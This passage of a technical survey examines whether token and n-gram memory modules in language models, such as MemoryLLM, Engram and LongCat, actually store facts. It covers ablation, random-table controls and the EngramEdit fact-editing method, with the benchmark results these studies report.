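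The remaining benchmark, ARC-Easy, asks school science questions without a passage, and it shows a large effect. The drop is already clear at α = 0.8, where perplexity on Wikipedia text rises by only 4.8 per cent and the model still works more or less normally. ARC-Easy falls from 51.6 to 44.1, while LAMBADA loses less than a point and HellaSwag and PIQA rise slightly. This is much better evidence than the result at half strength, where perplexity has more than doubled and the model is failing at ordinary text. It makes plausible a modest version of the conclusion, that some science questions depend on the feed-forward outputs more than everyday common sense does.

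Ndubuaku and colleagues independently support that version with their finding that attention-only models fell behind mostly where the context offered little help. But they had predicted that the gap would be largest on memorised answers, and it was instead largest on the opening questions of documents. Cases where the context offers little help only partly overlap with cases that need a stored fact.

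A drop under scaling may have causes other than lost information. *More Than Memory* (Yang, 2026) applies a similar intervention to one layer at a time, in four ordinary models that had to find information in long texts. Weakening a layer sometimes hurt performance and sometimes helped. The final feed-forward layer hurt performance in seven of eight combinations of model and task set, and 60 per cent of layers changed roles between finding a literal match and finding a match in meaning. If a layer only stored information, weakening it should mainly do harm. MemoryLLM's layers can't respond to context as those in Yang's models do, but their outputs still combine with attention, and a flat score like PIQA's could hide gains and losses that cancel out.

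Jaiswal and colleagues also applied the scaling to an ordinary model and report that it deteriorated faster overall. They break the results down by test only for MemoryLLM, so it's unclear whether an ordinary model would show the same split between ARC-Easy and the other tests.

Even a perfect split would not locate any particular fact, because α shrinks the entries for all tokens in every layer at once. A much narrower test, modeled on STEM, would replace the entry for "Spain" with an average of the entries for country names, then ask the model for Spain's capital, language and currency. If the model could no longer name Madrid but still handled the word "Spain" correctly in other respects, that would point to a stored fact rather than a general loss of vocabulary.

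### The price of removing context

Jaiswal and colleagues compared models trained on 50 billion tokens. Their parameter counts appear to exclude the embeddings. "Active" parameters are those that remain after the stored table replaces the feed-forward weights.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perplexity on C4 | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 737 million | 737 million | 19.73 | 25.49 |
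| MemoryLLM | 1,208 million | 402 million | 20.93 | 27.26 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 245 million | 22.08 | 29.98 |
| Ordinary | 265 million | 265 million | 23.19 | 32.22 |

MemoryLLM with 1,208 million parameters still predicts text worse than an ordinary model with 737 million. At equal total size, its perplexity on C4 is 12 per cent higher. It does better when only active parameters are counted, with the 245 million version beating an ordinary model with 265 million, but that count leaves out the large table. Leaving it out is reasonable when the aim is to run a model on a small device. Total size is the fairer measure of how much knowledge a model can hold per trained parameter, and by that measure restricting the feed-forward layers to the token clearly makes the model worse.

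MemoryLLM's weaker performance is consistent with the STEM experiment, in which a context-free gate pushed accuracy below that of an ordinary model. It also means that ordinary feed-forward layers do something useful that a per-token table cannot. They may, for example, combine a subject with a relation. An ordinary layer that receives "capital of" and "Spain" together can respond to the pair, whereas MemoryLLM must rely on attention to combine them.

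### Flex-MemoryLLM

Flex-MemoryLLM, from the same paper, gives some of the context back. It divides each feed-forward layer's parameters between a memory part, which still sees only the token, and a computing part, a linear module that reads the hidden state:

hidden state after = hidden state before + attention update + C_ℓ(hidden state) + F_ℓ(t)

Jaiswal and colleagues tried three ways of dividing the parameters between C_ℓ, the computing part, and the memory. In the one with the largest computing part, C_ℓ has 12.6 million parameters per layer and the memory has 21.0 million. After 150 billion training tokens, a model of this kind with 1,208 million parameters, 704 million of them active, came close to an ordinary model of the same total size and beat an ordinary model with 737 million. It takes 21.47 milliseconds per token, compared with 21.5 for the ordinary model and 14.4 for MemoryLLM,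 so it saves memory but almost no time.

It also loses much of what made MemoryLLM easier to trace. Across 24 layers, the computing parts add about 300 million shared weights that take the hidden state as input. If the stored vectors for "Spain" only identify the country, one of the computing parts can supply "Madrid" at the same position. A swap that produced "Berlin" would again be ambiguous, as it is in STEM. Because the computing parts are linear, one could still divide a score into exact shares with attention and rescaling held fixed. But a stored vector's share would now include any changes the computing parts made to that vector on the way to the score.

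The good performance therefore isn't evidence that context-free memory holds the knowledge. The model improved when it regained shared parameters that use context, and facts may have moved into those parameters. Scaling down each part separately would be a way to check this, especially on questions like those in ARC-Easy.

The Apple group's next design, *TIDE*, fully restores context. Every layer keeps an ordinary feed-forward block, and the model adds several token tables shared by all layers. A small router uses the hidden state to set how the table rows are mixed. Because the rows are trained freely, the table parameters have token labels again, as in STEM.

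The router can also give weight to an empty option that adds nothing. In the last layer of a 1B model with eight tables, this option gets 89 per cent of the weight for the most common tokens and 53 per cent for the rarest. The improvement over an ordinary model is also larger for rarer tokens, with prediction loss falling by 0.70 nats for the rarest tenth of tokens and by 0.07 for the most common. Many rare tokens are parts of names and technical terms, so the tables may be storing facts about them. *TIDE* offers a simpler explanation, that an ordinary embedding for a rare word gets too little training and the extra rows help the model tell that word from similar ones.

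## Engram: switching off an n-gram memory

In STEM and MemoryLLM, the current token alone determines what the model reads from memory. Engram, which DeepSeek and Peking University released in January 2026, looks up short sequences of tokens instead. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested storage more directly than the Spain swap did, by switching off Engram's memory in a trained model and measuring which abilities the model lost.

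### From a phrase to sixteen rows

The main Engram model is a mixture-of-experts transformer with 30 layers and 26.7 billion parameters. The memory accounts for 5.7 billion of these and feeds into layers 2 and 15. At each position in the text, each of the two memory modules goes through five steps.

1. Merge variants. Tokens that differ only in case, spacing or accents get the same number, so "Apple" and "apple" count as one. This shrinks the vocabulary by 23 per cent, to about 99,000.
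2. Form the n-grams. The module takes the last two tokens and the last three. At "Spain" in "The capital of Spain is", these are "of Spain" and "capital of Spain".
3. Hash them. A hash function is a fixed calculation that turns any input into a number within a given range. Engram applies eight different ones to each n-gram, and each result is a row number in a separate table.
4. Join the rows. Two n-grams with eight rows each give 16 rows, which together form the memory vector e.
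5. Gate the result. The module compares e with the hidden state h and scales its output accordingly:

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d ), update = α W_V e

Here d is the number of entries in the hidden state, norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. α is close to 1 when the retrieved vector fits the context, so the vector enters the network almost unchanged, and close to 0 when it doesn't.

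Engram's gate multiplies the whole vector by a single number, so it can't let through one entry and block another, as STEM's gate can. (Engram has four parallel hidden states, each with its own gate, but all four gates scale the same vector.) The lookup key can partly make up for this, because "capital of Spain" and "currency of Spain" are different n-grams with different rows. A row in Engram could therefore come closer to holding a single fact than a row in STEM.

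Engram's memory can also help at the position where the model predicts the answer. At "is", Engram looks up rows for "Spain is" and "of Spain is", while STEM's row contains no information about the country.

The drawback is that the rows for one n-gram may not cover other wordings of the same fact. No row belongs to "Spain" alone, and "The capital city of Spain is" produces the n-gram "city of Spain", which has different rows from "capital of Spain". If the fact about Madrid were in the rows for "capital of Spain", the model would need another copy, or some other way to retrieve it, for each new wording.

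With the gate held fixed, the update is a sum of 16 parts, one for each row, so each row has a definite share. But the last step, a small convolution, adds a nonlinear mixture of the gated vectors from the current position and from three, six and nine tokens earlier, so the output at "Spain" can contain traces of earlier phrases.

### Collisions

The 99,000 merged tokens can form about 9.8 billion pairs and 970 trillion triples. The published sizes imply that each table has only about 2.26 million rows of 80 numbers, so many n-grams must share a row, which is called a collision. Most possible triples never occur in real text, but if a billion did, about 440 would still share each row.

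Using eight tables solves this problem for the model, though not for someone tracing a fact. Here is an invented example with two tables:

| N-gram | Row in table 1 | Row in table 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "of Spain" | 3 | 1 |
| "blue whale" | 3 | 4 |
| "last Tuesday" | 2 | 1 |

Only "of Spain" selects the combination of row 3 and row 1, so the model can tell it apart from the other two. But neither row is used only for that phrase, and setting row 3 of the first table to zero would also remove half of what the model retrieves for "blue whale".

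Anyone can calculate which rows Engram reads for a given phrase, but working backwards from a row gives only a list of the n-grams that hash to it. These n-grams needn't have anything in common, because the hash ignores meaning. During training, every occurrence of any of them updates the row, so a common phrase may largely determine the contents of a row that it shares with a rare name.

Collisions may be avoidable for common phrases. Lin (2026), in *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, gave private rows to the 100,000 most frequent pairs and the 100,000 most frequent triples, while keeping the total number of parameters the same. Prediction loss was 4.480, against 4.481 with ordinary hashing, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Lin had hoped for better predictions and counts this as a negative result, but it is encouraging for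 tracing because private rows apparently did not reduce accuracy, although training ran about 11 per cent slower. The private rows covered 55 per cent of the lookups for pairs but only 23 per cent of those for triples, so most lookups for triples would still use shared rows. The models were also small and trained on just 82 million tokens, so the result may not hold for large ones.

### Released models with an n-gram memory

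At least two large released models now contain such a memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) adds Engram to a model with 552 billion other parameters and drops the convolution, which makes each row's share easier to calculate. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a single n-gram layer with a similar gate in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (2026) gives the dimensions of that layer's table, and *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that Qwen kept the convolution.

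| | Engram-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters outside the memory | 21 billion | 552 billion | 125 billion |
| Parameters in the memory | 5.7 billion | 196 billion | 51 billion |
| Length of n-grams | 2 and 3 | 2, 3 and 4 | 2 and 3 |
| Memory modules | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Rows per table | 2.3 million | about 16 million | 20 million |
| Rows read per position and module | 16 | 24 | 16 |

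The larger tables mean fewer collisions for n-grams of the same length. DeepSeek also uses four-token sequences, such as "capital of Spain is" from the running example, which contains both the subject and the relation and ends where the model has to predict "Madrid". Rows for this sequence could supply the answer, but they would be completing one particular phrase, and a small change of wording would bypass them.

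### The suppression experiment

Cheng and colleagues set the memory's output to zero while the trained model was answering questions and left everything else unchanged. The model kept 29 to 44 per cent of its original score on factual benchmarks, with the lowest figure on TriviaQA, a quiz without any supporting text. On reading comprehension, where a passage comes with the question, it kept 81 to 93 per cent, with the highest figure on a Chinese test called C3. They conclude that Engram "acts as the primary repository for parametric knowledge", meaning knowledge held in the weights rather than in the prompt.

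This split is much clearer than the one in the MemoryLLM experiment. The percentages slightly overstate how well reading comprehension holds up, because C3 is a multiple-choice test and a model could keep around 40 per cent of its score by guessing at random, whereas TriviaQA requires the exact answer. But guessing can't explain a gap between 29 and 93 per cent.

The researchers caution that suppression creates a "training-inference inconsistency", since the model was never trained to work without its memory. They expect this to add noise on tasks that mix several abilities, so they report only the two groups at the extremes. Scores for mathematics and general reasoning would also be useful. If they fell nearly as far as trivia scores, the memory would look less like a store of facts.

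I think the caveat matters more than they suggest. The same paper includes a model of equal size with more experts instead of a memory. It scores 48.8 on TriviaQA, against 50.7 for the model with Engram. If the suppression test used that same 27B Engram model, keeping 29 per cent of its score would leave it at about 15. That would be far below the model trained without a memory, and less than half the 33.0 of an ordinary model with only 4.1 billion parameters. The test therefore measures how heavily this trained model relies on its memory, not how much knowledge the memory adds.

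The gains from adding the memory aren't concentrated in factual tasks either. At equal size, Engram raised the score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, from 50.9 to 55.9, but raised the score on PopQA, which asks about less well-known entities, only from 19.2 to 19.4. The Qwen Team also kept total size constant, replacing experts with n-gram rows, and found no clear improvement on benchmarks. Adding a table without removing experts did help.

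The facts may still be in Engram's tables. Training may have put them there because the tables were available, while a model without tables puts the same facts in its experts. Another possibility, similar to the identity reading of the STEM swap, is that later layers hold the facts but need the memory to find them. Cheng and colleagues themselves argue that, with the memory, the early layers don't have to assemble a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" step by step. Without it, later layers might receive a half-assembled name and fail to retrieve the facts. Reading comprehension would survive because the model can often match words in the question to words in the passage without knowing who the person is. Both explanations therefore predict the split between the two kinds of test.

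Pictures of the gate don't settle the matter. The gate opens at the end of "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way", but also at the end of "By the way", which contains no fact to store. Each position also has eight gate values, and the researchers show the ones that best matched meaningful phrases.

### From a module to a single row

Even if the storage explanation is right, the experiment traces knowledge only to a module that makes up a fifth of the model. It switches off every row at once, so the result would be the same whether a fact was stored in one row or spread over hundreds. It compares the effects on different kinds of test, but doesn't show whether the model could lose its knowledge of Spain's capital and still know Spain's currency or Portugal's capital.

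A narrower version would be easy to run because the hash functions are known. At one position, the two modules read 32 rows, or 2,560 numbers. One could silence only the rows for "of Spain" and "capital of Spain", check whether the model stops answering "Madrid", and then ask it about Spain's currency. As a control, one could silence the same number of rows at another word in the prompt. One would also need to check for collisions by testing phrases that share some of the silenced rows. *EngramEdit* (2026) comes close to this, but it disables selected changes that its own editing method had made to the rows.

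### A memory filled with random numbers

If the rows hold knowledge, a model whose rows can't be trained should do much worse. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in an image generator in *Does Engram Do Memory Retrieval in Autoregressive Image Generation?* The model builds an image from 256 tokens, each standing for a small piece of visual content, and predicts them one after another as a language model predicts text. The researchers added Engram modules that use the last two and three image tokens to look up table rows. They trained one version as usual. In another, they filled the tables with random numbers and kept these fixed while training the rest of the model.

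They judged the images mainly by the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A standard image-recognition network turns every image into a list of features. One then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set:

FID = |μ_real − μ_gen|² + Tr( Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^½ )

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The result is zero if the two means match and the two covariances match, so lower is better. Scores based on 10,000 images are higher than scores based on 50,000, so the two columns below aren't comparable.

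| Model | FID, 50,000 images | FID, 10,000 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No memory, same total size | 2.02 | |
| Learned table | 2.43 | 4.89 |
| Frozen random table | 2.53 | |
| Learned table, gate fixed at 0.1 | | 4.49 |
| Learned table, memory switched off after training | | 115.09 |

Random numbers in the memory did almost as well as learned ones on the first measure and better on the second, the Inception Score (285 against 259, where higher is better). Yet switching the memory off in the trained model ruined the images. The model that never had a memory did best of all, so the damage can't have come from losing something that image generation needs. The rest of the network had adapted to receiving a signal from the memory and failed without it.

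In the same study, when Wang and colleagues replaced a learned table with random numbers after training, the token that the intact model had ranked first fell to an average rank of about 1,314. When the table held random numbers from the start of training, FID rose by only 0.10.

Ablation can seriously mislead anyone using it to find stored facts, because removing a component can ruin a model's performance even when the component's learned contents add very little.

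A frozen random table still gives the network a way to identify phrases. Two different n-grams almost always get different combinations of rows, and the trainable weights can learn what to do with each combination. This is the purest case of the identity reading, because the table itself holds no learned information.

Wang and colleagues go further, arguing that even the learned table doesn't retrieve specific content. When they looked up rows using tokens from other images, the results hardly differed between matching images and deliberately mismatched ones. But tokens from randomly chosen images disturbed the predictions about 50 per cent more by one measure, and even those from matching images disturbed them somewhat, so "weakly specific" would describe the retrieval better than "not specific".

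There are good reasons to doubt that the control carries over to language. An image model can predict a patch of fur or sky fairly well from the patches around it, but a language model has to store the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain, because it can't derive the name from other context about Spain. FID also compares whole populations of images, so it might barely change if thousands of associations were lost. And at equal size the memory made images slightly worse, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that it improved text prediction and most benchmarks, and that loss kept falling as they enlarged the tables from 258,000 to 10 million slots. The falling loss suggests that learned contents matter in language, although a larger random table would also have fewer collisions and might improve too.

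### The nearest controls in language models

Nobody appears to have published a run with a frozen random table in a language model. The closest substitute is Kocur's *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026), which studies Chorus, a related design that adds hashed n-gram tables to a model's input and attention. Kocur trained small models on Polish texts printed before 1918 and gave them a quiz of 688 questions, each with several dozen possible answers. The table shows the share they answered correctly. For the third column, Kocur set the n-gram tables to zero after training. The last column is for models trained without n-gram tables but otherwise the same size.

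| Parameters without the tables | With n-gram tables | Tables set to zero | Never had tables |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 million | 0.089 | 0.054 | 0.076 |
| 47 million | 0.146 | 0.060 | 0.123 |
| 107 million | 0.211 | 0.045 | 0.161 |
| 204 million | 0.218 | 0.054 | 0.230 |
| 349 million | 0.240 | 0.067 | 0.233 |

Without the tables, the largest model keeps 28 per cent of its score, very close to the 29 per cent for Engram on TriviaQA. But a model that never had them scores 0.233, nearly the same as the 0.240 with them. Here too, removing a component late makes it look far more necessary than training a model without it does. The tables seem to help clearly only at 107 million parameters, and even that is uncertain, because two training runs of the same plain model also differed significantly.

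As with Engram, the tables may still contain facts that the plain models store elsewhere, and one of Kocur's results gives some support for this. Chorus consists of the n-gram rows plus a fixed part, which includes the gates and a table with one row per token. At 47 million parameters, the fixed part alone lowered the prediction loss by 0.012 nats, and the complete module lowered it by 0.049. On the quiz, the model with only the fixed part scored 0.110, slightly below the plain model's 0.123. So the fixed part alone achieves little in text, unlike in images. But removing the n-gram rows also removes the distinct identifier that a random table would have given each phrase, so it's still unclear whether the rows help through what they contain or by identifying the phrase.

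A model can also learn not to use its memory. In *Think Twice* (2026), Vollmer reports on Metis-1.6, whose larger version had 10.2 billion parameters plus an n-gram table of 1.77 billion. The gates closed by themselves during training, and deleting the table changed the prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats. Parts of the model were trained with the wrong optimiser because of a set-up mistake, and Vollmer makes all conclusions about the design conditional on that. Still, adding a large table evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will store knowledge in it.

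The missing experiment would need three language models with the same backbone and training text: one with a learned table, one with a frozen random table and one with no table. Comparing the first two on trivia questions would show how much the contents of the rows add. Researchers could then switch off the memory in both of those models. If the model with random rows also lost most of its TriviaQA score, such a drop could no longer count as evidence of stored facts, because random rows never contained any. The case that Engram stores knowledge would be much stronger if only the model with learned rows lost most of its score.

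## Editing facts through n-gram memory: EngramEdit

Switching off a whole memory shows how heavily a trained model relies on it. Writing new facts into the memory allows a finer test, because the experimenter knows exactly which parameters changed and can undo the changes one fact at a time. In October 2026 Hongru Cai and six colleagues published *EngramEdit*, a method that revises facts by changing only what a model looks up for short phrases. They made thousands of edits in one large model and then disabled some of them selectively.

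### A memory at the model's input

The model is LongCat-Flash-Lite, which the Chinese company Meituan released in January 2026. It has 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram tables. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, describe the lookup. At each position, the model takes the last two, three and four tokens and looks up each sequence in four hashed tables. A projection stretches each of the 12 rows to the length of a hidden state, and the model averages them with the token's ordinary embedding:

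input vector = ( E[t] + sum of the 12 projected rows ) / 13

In "The capital of Spain is", the three sequences ending at "Spain" are "of Spain", "capital of Spain" and "The capital of Spain". The published sizes imply about ten million rows per table, so collisions are common here too.

Unlike Engram, LongCat has no gate, and its memory acts only at the bottom of the network. Everything above it, the equivalent of 28 ordinary layers, is a standard mixture-of-experts transformer. Changing the memory's output at "Spain" is therefore a bit like giving the model a slightly different input word, so a changed answer is as ambiguous as in the STEM swap.

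Liu and colleagues also trained a model of the same total size with more experts instead of n-gram tables. After 1.3 trillion training tokens, the model with tables scored higher on the reasoning tasks in BBH (43.7 against 38.5) and about three points higher on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, but slightly lower on MMLU (64.0 against 64.8). As with Engram, the benefit isn't concentrated in tests of knowledge. They also tried STEM's design, which predicted text less accurately than n-gram tables of equal size.

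### From a new answer to a set of vectors

In one CounterFact record, the edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. EngramEdit makes this edit in four steps.

1. Rephrase the prompt. The model writes four other versions of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", mainly varying the words just before the name. Those words affect which n-grams the model looks up at the name.
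2. Find the change. At the last token of the name, the method adds a vector δ to the memory's output and adjusts δ by gradient descent until the model predicts "English". All five phrasings share one δ. As in ROME, a penalty discourages changes to the predictions after "Danielle Darrieux is a".
3. List the n-grams. For each phrasing, the method records which n-grams end at that last token.
4. Divide the change. It gives each n-gram j a vector u_j, chosen so that the vectors picked up by any one phrasing add up to roughly δ.

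The fourth step handles a batch of 100 edits at once, because different facts may use the same n-gram. It solves a regularised least-squares problem:

minimise ‖AU − B‖² + Σ_j λ_j ‖u_j‖²

Each row of the matrix A stands for one phrasing and each column for one n-gram, with a 1 where the phrasing contains the n-gram at the right place and a 0 elsewhere. U stacks the vectors u_j, and B stacks the desired changes. The penalty λ_j is larger for short and common n-grams, since unrelated text is more likely to contain them. With Λ as the diagonal matrix of penalties, the solution is

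U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹ AᵀB

Suppose someone wants the model to answer that Spain's capital is Berlin and its currency is the yen. In this invented example, vectors have two entries, the capital edit needs the change (4, 0), and the currency edit needs (0, 4). The lookup uses only pairs and triples, so the two prompts share "of Spain". With a penalty of 1.2 on that pair and 0.25 on each triple, the solution is:

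| N-gram | Added vector |
| --- | --- |
| "of Spain" | (0.5, 0.5) |
| "capital of Spain" | (2.8, −0.4) |
| "currency of Spain" | (−0.4, 2.8) |

The capital prompt retrieves the first two vectors, which add up to (3.3, 0.1), fairly close to its target. The currency prompt gets (0.1, 3.3). But "the south of Spain" now gets (0.5, 0.5), an unintended change. Lowering the penalty on "of Spain" to 0.4 would double that side effect to (1, 1).

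The triples can separate the two facts here because the relation comes before the name. In "Spain's capital" and "Spain's currency", the relation comes after the name, so the lookups at "Spain" are identical. The lookups are also identical when a name has four or more tokens, because the name fills every lookup by itself. Five phrasings with three n-grams each could give a fact up to 15 different n-grams, but the average was only 4.7, so this overlap seems to be usual in these experiments. If so, most of the added vectors belong to a name, and the model retrieves them in nearly any sentence about that person, whatever the relation.

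Cai and colleagues store a separate vector for each exact n-gram and add it to the memory's output whenever the n-gram occurs, rather than overwriting the hashed tables. This prevents collisions between edits, but it also puts the new facts in new parameters and leaves the pretrained rows with their old values.

### Two thousand edits

The main test applied 2,000 CounterFact edits in sequence. In the table, generalisation is the paraphrase score and specificity is the neighbourhood score. All figures are percentages.

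| Method | What it changes | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | nothing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit | experts in one layer | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning of n-gram vectors | n-grams at the end of the name | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| Fine-tuning of the hashed tables | rows for every token of the prompt | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 |
| EngramEdit | n-grams at the end of the name | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

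ZsRE, a set of factual questions, is stricter than CounterFact because each token of the answer must be the model's first choice, given the correct tokens before it. On ZsRE, EngramEdit scored 97.3 for efficacy and 93.7 for generalisation. The next-best method, UnKE, which edits the experts, scored 86.9 and 79.0.

Most of the advantage in generalisation comes from the rephrased prompts. Without them, EngramEdit's score on CounterFact drops to 75.0, and with them plain fine-tuning of the n-gram vectors rises from 59.1 to 90.7. Solving for all phrasings jointly also matters, since solving for each one separately gives 72.8. About 2 per cent of the held-out rewordings contained none of the n-grams edited for their fact, and these accounted for half of all failures. An edit therefore works on prompts that contain its n-grams but often fails on others. The rewordings never change the subject's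 name, so this is still an easy test of rewording.

The comparison with MoEEdit provides the kind of baseline that the STEM experiments lacked, because it edits labelled and unlabelled parameters in the same model. The results favour the labelled ones. Both memory methods that attach vectors to exact n-grams kept specificity at 85.2, while editing the experts lowered it to 63.5. The drop to 66.6 for the hashed tables is harder to interpret, because that method changed pretrained rows, which different n-grams can share because of hash collisions, and also edited the n-grams at every token of the prompt, including common ones.

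The neighbourhood prompts seldom contain an edited n-gram, so testing on them could reveal little damage from the edits. If the added vectors are mostly tied to n-grams in Danielle Darrieux's name, the model also retrieves them for prompts about her birthplace and profession, and none of the reported scores covers such prompts.

EngramEdit's specificity also looks worse on ZsRE. After 2,000 edits, 5.3 per cent of answers to unrelated questions went from right to wrong, compared with 2.3 per cent for MoEEdit and 3.0 per cent for UnKE, even though those two editors change shared expert weights and EngramEdit changes only n-gram vectors. With plain fine-tuning of n-gram vectors the figure was 5.1 per cent, so the least-squares step is probably not the cause. I don't see an obvious explanation, and Cai and colleagues don't offer one.

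After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96 per cent of its average score on six tests of general ability, each with 100 questions. The largest drop was on MRPC, in which the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. This may be because the memory is tied to wording, so two sentences with the same meaning can retrieve different vectors.

### Chains of edited facts

A model should also be able to use a stored fact when a question doesn't mention it directly. MQuAKE, a benchmark of 3,000 cases, tests this by editing several facts and then asking a question that requires combining them. In one case, the edits make the football manager Fernando Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom and Emmerson Mnangagwa its head of state. The model must then name the head of state of the country where Santos is a citizen.

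When the model had to answer at once, EngramEdit got about 6 per cent of cases right, hardly better than ordinary fine-tuning. Allowing it to write out its reasoning first raised this to about 25 per cent, nearly three times the best baseline. By number of facts in the chain, the scores in per cent were:

| Facts to combine | EngramEdit, direct answer | EngramEdit, written reasoning | Best other method, written reasoning |
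| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9.5 | 36.9 | 12.6 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 20.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 15.1 | 9.7 |

The lookup rule plausibly explains the jump. Once the model has written "the United Kingdom", those words bring in the vectors for the second edit. If the model only works out the country internally, the name never appears in the text, so there is nothing to look up. If this is right, the model can use the new fact only when the text contains the phrase. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the other editors also did badly on direct answers, and there are no figures for how well the unedited model combines facts it learned in training.

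### Disabling the edits

The main evidence on where the edits are located comes from a test on CounterFact, in which 2,000 edits added 9,253 vectors. The edited model favoured the new answer on 5,850 of 6,000 prompts, which consisted of the original 2,000 and two rewordings of each. Cai and colleagues then disabled some of the added vectors while the model was running and counted how many of those 5,850 prompts no longer led it to favour the new answer.

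| Vectors disabled | How many | Prompts that failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Those written for the fact in question | 4.7 on average | 5,228 |
| Randomly chosen others, matched in number and n-gram length | 4.7 on average | 0 |

Disabling all 9,253 vectors had almost the same effect as disabling only the few that belonged to the fact. Going by the scores before editing, about 638 of the 6,000 prompts already favoured the new answer. The 622 that still favoured it after disabling are therefore roughly what one would expect with no edit, so they aren't evidence of a second copy either.

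For the new facts, this is the clearest localisation result so far. The answer "English" for Danielle Darrieux depends on a few vectors whose phrases are known, and removing other vectors makes no difference. But part of this result follows from the set-up. The vectors are additions to an otherwise unchanged model, so removing them all must restore the old answers. Randomly chosen vectors mostly belong to phrases that the prompt doesn't contain, so the model would never have used them. Beyond that, the experiment shows that edits made for other facts contribute practically nothing to this one.

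The edit provides no evidence about where "French" was stored. The pretrained rows, experts and attention remained active in every condition. When the vectors for "English" were disabled, the model went back to favouring "French" on average, so the edit had overridden the old fact without removing it. The old association could be in the hashed rows for "Danielle Darrieux", in the experts, or spread over both. The search for δ can't distinguish these cases, because it accepts any change at the input that makes the rest of the network predict "English". The settings also allowed δ to be up to 32 times as long as the memory vector it was added to, although a limit of eight times gave nearly the same scores.

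Testing whether the pretrained rows for "Danielle Darrieux" store the old fact would require removing those rows instead of the added vectors. LongCat would suit this test well because the ordinary token embeddings would still identify the name in the input.

### When facts share a row

Edits interfered with each other mainly where they used the same n-gram. In a longer run of 5,000 CounterFact edits, 433 facts (8.66 per cent) shared at least one n-gram with another edited fact. Of these, 48 (about 11 per cent) failed on their own prompt, compared with one of the other 4,567. Conflicts were rare because only 285 of the 22,778 edited n-grams were shared, but in STEM every fact about Spain would overlap with the others.

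The edits also damaged unrelated facts in a similar way. After 2,000 edits, the model gave wrong answers to 567 of the 17,534 neighbourhood prompts it had previously answered correctly. In 92 per cent of these cases, the prompt contained an edited n-gram, usually one edited for a different fact.

The experiment closest to STEM varied the lengths of the n-grams that EngramEdit could edit. A length of one means a single token's ordinary embedding.

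| Lengths edited | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 87.4 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 83.2 | 86.6 |
| 2 | 98.3 | 96.4 | 84.5 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 99.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |

Edits attached to longer n-grams affect fewer other facts but miss more rewordings. Adding single tokens improved nothing and lowered specificity. It was 86.8 before editing, and fell by 1.6 points without single tokens and by 12.2 with them. Single tokens reduce specificity because they occur in many unrelated inputs. For example, the last token of a surname may also end dozens of other names, and a vector attached to that token affects all of them.

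This result bears on the idea that a row per token makes knowledge editable fact by fact, because a token is easy to identify but isn't specific to one fact. The result doesn't carry over exactly to STEM, because LongCat adds its single-token vectors at the input in every context, whereas STEM's gates could learn to suppress parts of a row in contexts where they don't belong. There was also no run that edited single tokens alone. For a name such as "Spain", which has its own token, the figure may not capture the main damage, which would be to other facts about Spain.

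### Writing facts into rows that never held them

In *Writability and the Pathway*, Gao, Tian and colleagues (2026) attached two n-gram memory modules with random contents to GPT-2 and froze the rest of the model. They then wrote in 50 invented facts, such as "Altherion was founded in the year 1380", by changing only the table rows. The edited model completed all 50 sentences correctly.

The facts were hard to retrieve in any other form. When the researchers asked for them as questions, the right answer appeared somewhere in the output only 5.3 per cent of the time. The rows used at the end of a question never overlapped with the rows they had written. Training the module's shared projections as well raised the figure to 28.7 per cent, but the model then also gave answers stored in the memory to 31 per cent of questions about invented subjects it had never been taught. Some of the improvement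 may therefore come from the model giving those answers indiscriminately.

The researchers also edited the pretrained tables of two large models. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, they made the first token of the wanted answer the model's top choice for all 132 targets, including 93 where it hadn't been before. In one case, it had ranked below 2,000 other tokens before the edit. They restored the table after each trial, so they didn't test how the edits would work together. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cruder search without gradients produced one new success and one new failure in six trials.

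*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) gives a second worked-out method for writing into such a memory. It is meant to store personal facts, such as the name of a user's doctor, without changing how the model behaves for anyone else. Li trained four small models with the Engram design of Cheng and colleagues, the largest with 1.22 billion parameters. To add a fact, Li uses a few steps of gradient descent to set the values of the roughly 16 hashed rows that the model reads at the end of a phrase such as "my doctor is".

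Each step of such a write can be observed. At the trigger phrase, the gate rose from 0.02 to 0.99, so the new row opens its own gate. For all 16 facts tested, the hidden states at every other position in the sentence were unchanged. This presumably depends on the trigger coming last, since attention would carry the change to any later word. A row calculated directly from the answer's output vector pointed fairly clearly towards it, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6. The trained rows worked much better but had a similarity of only 0.16 to 0.24, so a row can produce an answer reliably without closely resembling it.

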